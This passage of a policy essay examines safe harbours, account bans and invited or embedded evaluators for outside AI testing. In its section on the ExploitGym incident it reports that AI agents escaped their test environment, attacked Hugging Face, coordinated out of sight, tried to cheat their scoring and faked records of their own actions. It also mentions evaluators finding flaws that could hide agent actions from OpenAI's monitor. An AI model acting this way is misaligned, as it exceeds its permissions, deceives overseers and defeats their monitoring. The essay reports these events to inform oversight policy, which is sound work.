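2. When the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
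3. If there is one, they check whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the prompts fit the plan, and whether the tester has published flaws without giving the required notice.
4. If they are still worried, they can suspend the account and contact the tester's supervisor. The tester can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

A registered tester could still be locked out for weeks. The sketch would protect a professor much better than a freelance journalist, who may have no institution to name and no supervisor for the company to call.

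### Who decides what counts as good faith

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both offered some protection for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A company has more reason to question a tester's motives when a flaw could lead to a lawsuit than when it is trivial, so it may deny protection when the tester needs it. The tester also can't know before starting how the company will decide.

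If a court decides instead, both sides have to produce evidence. For bans, the independent reviewer would do the same job.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, in a copy from December 2025, says the company will "generally presume" good faith if the tester abides by the policy. Anthropic's bounty rules had the same language when the company published them on HackerOne in 2026. The presumption gives testers some protection, because a tester who followed the rules could cite it to the company. But "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic alone decides when to make one.

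### The open letter and OpenAI's change

The researchers released an open letter with the paper in March 2024, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Klyman and colleagues. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its requests for the legal safe harbour and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access. Independent review would protect testers who follow the rules from "counterproductive account suspensions". Unlike the paper, the letter as quoted did not ask companies to reinstate anyone they had banned.

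Before the letter came out, OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and, in late January 2024, widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbour among the seven developers they examined, though they weren't sure what it covered. The word "academic" might exclude a reporter or an artist. They had emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, but received no reply. In a July 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI made a slightly broader promise of safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed the policy.

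No other company went as far. Kapoor told VentureBeat that most of the companies the team had contacted were willing to talk, but none had made a firm commitment. In a June memo, Klyman and colleagues reported that several unnamed companies would not change their practices until the government compelled them. They reminded Congress that leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They also proposed adding AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect research on social media.

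Safe harbours for outside testers became a familiar idea among specialists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which participants were asked to rate 37 ways of reducing the most serious risks, including access for vetted researchers with both legal and technical safe harbours.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026 the bounty firm HackerOne launched a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised. The company also commits to take no legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support testers if third parties bring claims over authorised research (HackerOne, 2026). These commitments closely resemble the legal promise from 2024, and HackerOne's guide for its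 customers refers to the later work by Longpre and colleagues.

HackerOne's framework covers much more than security. According to the guide, testers may probe a model's behaviour, its unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance, then wrote its own framework for industry.

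HackerOne's guide sides with researchers, saying that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to best practices and standards, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively without clear evidence of bad faith. However, the guide doesn't say who should settle a continuing disagreement, and a company's lawyers can still reject a best practice.

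HackerOne's announcement and guide don't mention account bans, and the guide describes a safe harbour as protection from legal action. The exemption from restrictive terms might help indirectly, because a company that has lifted its rule against jailbreaks for a tester would find it hard to justify closing the tester's account under that rule. But it could cite another rule or none, and it would have no duty to restore the account.

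It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters in January. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to switch on the AI safe harbour themselves, whereas the older version for ordinary software is on by default for new programmes. In mid-2026, Anthropic's HackerOne bounty rules still let the company alone decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, and they excluded jailbreaks and harmful output. Those rules conflict with the safe harbour if Anthropic has adopted it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI hosts its bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so OpenAI might have to become a HackerOne customer before it could adopt the safe harbour.

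HackerOne sells the programmes that carry this safe harbour promise. It tells customers in its guide that testers may prefer companies that display the safe harbour badge, which is both a reason to adopt the terms and a sales pitch. The terms are still useful, because a standard text saves testers from interpreting dozens of policies, much as standard licences did for open-source software. But they give testers no protection against companies that aren't HackerOne customers.

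### What the developers promise in their own policies

The table compares the protections from lawsuits that developers themselves offer outside testers. The entries for Google, Meta, Cohere and Midjourney date from the March 2024 comparison by Longpre and colleagues, and those companies may have changed their policies since.

| Developer | Protection from lawsuits | Does it cover flaws in the model's output? |
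|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for research that follows its policy | In 2024, yes, with unclear limits; later rules point both ways |
| Anthropic | Yes, for security research, at its sole discretion | Not under its security policy; it takes jailbreak reports separately |
| Google | Unclear | No |
| Meta | Yes, for security and privacy research, at its sole discretion | Only in part, such as training data leaking from Llama 2 |
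| Cohere | No explicit promise | It permits adversarial testing if the tester reports the results |
| Midjourney | None | No |

Longpre and colleagues say in one passage that Google offers legal protection for security research, but their comparison records no safe harbour for the company, so its position is unclear. Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses, differed from the rest by allowing deliberate attacks on its model and requiring testers to report forbidden output immediately, while making no legal promise. A tester might prefer this permission to a legal promise that doesn't cover testing the model itself.

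OpenAI's position has become less clear since 2024. In its vulnerability disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith. But its policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, false answers and ways around its content rules, and tells people to report them through other channels. OpenAI invites some of that work through its Safety Bug Bounty, while its usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Someone who stays within the bounty's scope can argue that OpenAI solicited the test. A tester who wants to measure racial bias would rely on the 2024 wording, if it still applies.

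Anthropic's security rules don't cover jailbreaks, and they would be awkward for model testers even if they did. Researchers must do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability probably exists, according to CyberScoop. This makes sense for a login page flaw, where one successful entry proves the flaw exists and a second could expose another customer's data. But a model flaw that appears in 5% of answers may take hundreds of prompts to measure. The policy supports researchers' right to publish, though Anthropic wants to coordinate the timing.

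None of this protects testers' accounts from bans. Longpre said in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that nothing like the combined proposal existed. The developers' more recent policies on outside testing mainly cover what to report and where.

### The European code of practice

The broadest promise against retaliation is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that make the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to those models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing the models or publishing the results. Closing an account to punish a critical finding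 would surely count as technical retaliation.

The evaluators must meet conditions much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is about six weeks, or roughly half the usual 90 days.

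OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The promise therefore binds several companies whose own policies offer no technical safe harbour, but it covers few of the people in this dispute. It applies to evaluators given access by the company under criteria the company publishes, not to customers who start testing with an ordinary subscription. The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Copied film frames fall under the code's copyright chapter, which has no equivalent protection for testers.

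### Would abusers pose as researchers?

Developers' main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on how people behave, which is judged afterwards, rather than on who they are. Filling in the right form would not protect an extortionist, because extortion breaks the rules and a court will recognise that.

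This works well for lawsuits, because a company can wait six months to find out whether a tester kept to the rules, and sue if the tester didn't. But a company has to decide whether to ban someone before it knows what they will do with the answers. If the person is building a weapon, a careful judgment afterwards comes too late. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases would also be hard to catch this way, since most of what they typed looked like ordinary research and some might have had a real institution to vouch for them.

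The 2024 sketch partly deals with impostors by letting the company suspend a registered tester first and review the case later, so registering doesn't give an impostor immunity. Registration also makes the reviews manageable. If 2,000 projects registered in a year and the classifier flagged them all, checking each for an hour would take one person about a working year. Some impostors would still get through, so a company might reasonably exclude the most dangerous biology work from the promise and keep it for testers it knows.

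Klyman and colleagues went further, arguing that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This claim is too strong. Some adversaries would, but a tester who gets a model to write detailed weapons instructions has produced something dangerous, and publishing the method would give it to people who could never have found it themselves. The 2024 paper was more careful, conceding that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

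One argument for a safe harbour is that testers have a reason to behave well if their protection depends on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work under an agreement with the developer, proposes a safe harbour that lasts only while they use the agreed methods and stay within scope. The same would hold for outsiders. At present, a careful tester who reports privately and a careless one who posts a working jailbreak can lose their accounts under the same clause.

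### The promises applied to Southen and log4j

Midjourney never sued Southen after he showed its model copying films, but it warned in its terms that "we're going to come find You" if a user knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money. A legal safe harbour would have removed that threat for his testing. It would not have stopped a studio from suing him, and if one had, Midjourney would have had to vouch for him publicly.

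The technical safe harbour would have given him only limited help, even though he co-wrote the paper. He posted his results as he got them instead of reporting them and waiting. He had not registered anything, and he is the only one of the 23 authors listed without an institution. Under the sketch in the appendix, Midjourney could have suspended him and refused to make an exception. He told VentureBeat that his first ban came within 8 hours, and later told Plunkett it was 12. No review could have finished in either time.

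He would have done better under the general promise, without the sketch's tests. Midjourney could not have limited his work for being against its interests, and an independent reviewer might have ordered his account restored. The reviewer would first have had to decide whether he was acting in good faith, since he hoped Disney would notice his pictures. He probably was, because he was exposing a real flaw and harmed no other user, but Midjourney would have had grounds to argue otherwise. He would still have lost the nearly $300 he said the three bans had cost him.

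Neither promise covers Log4j, because both protect research into the company's own AI system. He was studying a Samsung television and says he used OpenAI's tools only to help with reverse engineering. He would have needed a promise from each company, since OpenAI can't waive Samsung's right to sue him and a promise from Samsung wouldn't restore his ChatGPT account. OpenAI's promise would also have had to cover customers who use its models to examine other products.

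The appeal process in the 2024 sketch might not have been quicker for him either, since it allows 30 days and he got his account back in 11. An explanation would have been more useful, because if OpenAI had told him which requests it had flagged, he could have shown on the first day that the television was his.

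## Can invited evaluators replace uninvited ones?

A safe harbour would protect people who test a model without being asked. AI companies have put more effort into choosing which outsiders to work with, which they now do in five main ways. Researcher access programmes give academics free or cheap use of a model. Some organisations test a new model before its release. Vetted access lets people who defend computer systems use a model that refuses fewer of their requests. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. Auditors check the company's conduct against a standard.

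In all five arrangements, the company normally chooses the outsiders and can end their access by closing an account or letting a contract lapse. The arrangements differ more in who pays and what the outsiders may publish.

| Arrangement | How the company chooses | Who pays | What the outsider may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programme | From applications | The company, in credits for using the model | Usually their own results |
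| Testing before release | By invitation | The company offers to, though some testers decline | At OpenAI, only what the company approves |
| Vetted security access | From applications, with identity checks | The customer, unless the company subsidises it | OpenAI's help page sets no special limit |
| Embedded evaluators | By negotiation | Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture; the non-profit METR takes no fee | Anything from a broad summary to a full report with some deletions |
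| Outside auditors | As it likes, unless a law says otherwise | Usually the company under audit | Depends on the contract or the law |

Researcher access programmes help pay for testing but usually leave the ordinary usage policy in place, so receiving credits doesn't give a researcher permission to jailbreak the model.

### Testing before release

Outsiders have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what these testers receive and the agreements they sign. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations read its hidden reasoning. A year earlier, OpenAI had threatened to withdraw o1 from customers who tried to see that model's hidden reasoning.

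OpenAI's invited testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. One contract excerpt treats whatever a tester discovers with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from the public version. Under that second contract, someone who found a flaw before release could find it again after release with an ordinary account, but the rule against "unsolicited safety testing" would then apply.

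According to OpenAI, no payment depends on a tester's findings. A tester may still hope for another invitation, and OpenAI decides whether to send one.

Invited reviewers can change what a company does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI also works with government institutes in the US and Britain, under agreements that its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary.

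### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April the company planned to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The scheme governs who may use Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems.

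Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI said on its help page in June that approval isn't automatic and that buying a subscription doesn't guarantee access to its specialised security model. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended work, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A security firm with well-known clients can easily demonstrate that ability, but a hobbyist may struggle to do so.

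Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) confirms the gap between the vetted and standard models that news reports often quoted. On an internal test of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the standard model completed 1.5%.

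But Daybreak Blue users got only 2.0%. People who had passed OpenAI's checks for the first tier were hardly better off on these requests than ordinary customers, because the model still refused. The test also measures how often a model complies, which is a poor measure of its skill. In another OpenAI test, which required models to find vulnerabilities and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

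OpenAI monitors vetted users and requires them to make legal statements about their work. From 1 September it also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. CafeF reported that OpenAI had not published a price by late October, but the company had promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used within six months, with priority for defenders short of resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*).

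Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's list of suitable work includes reverse engineering, so log4j's work on his television should have qualified, though it isn't clear whether he had applied. On the same help page, OpenAI defines "cyber abuse", the label on his ban, as compromising a system. Work with both good and bad uses counts as cyber abuse only if the user is malicious or lacks authorisation.

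Trusted Access does little to help people who report model flaws. It lets them use OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities in other systems, but the usage policy still restricts what they may do to the models themselves. Approved users can also still be banned, and some vetted customers lost their accounts in June.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, which tests how well AI agents can exploit a given software vulnerability. Some agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August alongside OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

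*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked records of their own actions, always on a small scale. Nobody with an ordinary account could have found any of this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's private logs.

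The investigators originally had two days on site at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts covering the agents that a simple search had linked to the main message board. In its copy of the report, Redwood Research adds that the team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team could not run the internal model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems directly.

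According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, being able to run every model involved and search the training data. The team couldn't run every model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and how well the company was investigating it. OpenAI added the last of the team's seven questions, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed, and it had, because of the impossible tasks.

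OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. But the investigators could describe their terms, and they stated at the front that, apart from these quotations and any removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

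Wijk and colleagues spent those credits on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading because the transcripts were too long for three people. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. The team caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, they admit that these concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating the deletions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency that investigates transport accidents has.

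METR and Redwood accepted tighter limits in a separate exercise at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with deletions that the researchers could not reveal, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

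### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

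Anthropic's next choice answered that objection better. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for deletions only in listed categories, such as customer data and model design details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Among evaluators with less access, those in the middle tier can publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission.

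These terms still leave readers dependent on the company. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks deleted. Whether the pace can continue depends heavily on those bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on an important part of the argument.

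OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC article republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals will make evaluators less useful, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

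On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models work against their developer's intentions, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The other projects are narrower. METR is examining one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

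Apollo negotiated some useful protections, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to delete confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

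Even so, OpenAI's employees have much more freedom than the assessors. The assessors can't read its internal Slack messages, and if staff who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These details come from HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside teams. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its main complaint.

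### Audits

An evaluator finds out what a model does, while an auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps its promises. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Such assessment is mostly voluntary so far. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to independent outside review of their safety controls, but President Trump signalled that he would leave enforcement to them. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. A legal duty can stop a company from ending outside scrutiny altogether, but if the company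 still picks and pays its auditor, as companies do with accountants, it can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

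### What each kind of tester can do

The best argument for inviting evaluators is that some failures leave no trace outside the company, such as the message board in the Hugging Face case and the holes in OpenAI's monitoring system. A promise not to ban outside testers would not have helped anyone find either.

Invited testing can also be less dangerous. A biologist can test a model without safeguards on a secured machine and give the results to the company, so malicious users learn nothing. The company knows who the biologist is without having to guess from the prompts. But every outsider with deep access is a possible source of leaks. CNA mentions companies' fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

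Uninvited testers don't need the company's approval to publish, and they don't have to worry that a harsh report will lose their organisation its next visit. METR can resist some of this pressure because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and doesn't need fees from the companies. But it still depends on them for access, without which it could not do this work.

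Uninvited evaluators are also a more varied group. The evaluators to whom OpenAI and Anthropic have given the most access specialise in dangerous abilities and in models that act against their makers' wishes. Southen recognised a copied film frame because he works in film. A company could invite film artists too, and OpenAI already consults panels of doctors and experts on well-being. But a company has to know what question it wants answered before it can choose an evaluator, while uninvited users can find flaws without looking for them, as Boucher did when he came across his first nude picture while illustrating a book.

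### Copied films and unwanted nudity

Invited evaluators might not have found what Southen and Boucher found. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed outside tests of long independent tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. The assessments it announced in November 2026 cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Neither list includes copyright or nudity. Nudity might matter more to a company that sells images, since OpenAI's main products answer in text. But Midjourney, which does sell images, was not one of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

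Of the two, a company is more likely to test for nudity. A report that Midjourney's filter failed on beach scenes would have helped the company enforce its own rule. An invited tester with a few hundred varied prompts would probably have noticed the problem.

A company has less reason to invite someone to look for copied films, because a studio could use the results against the company, as Disney did with Southen's pictures. An evaluator who had not seen a film also might not recognise a frame from it.

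If an invited tester had found the frames, a contract like OpenAI's could have kept them private. A studio that sued could still have obtained them, because an excerpt from OpenAI's contract allows court-ordered disclosures. But the studio would first have needed a reason to suspect that the frames existed, and in Midjourney's case Southen provided one by posting them publicly.
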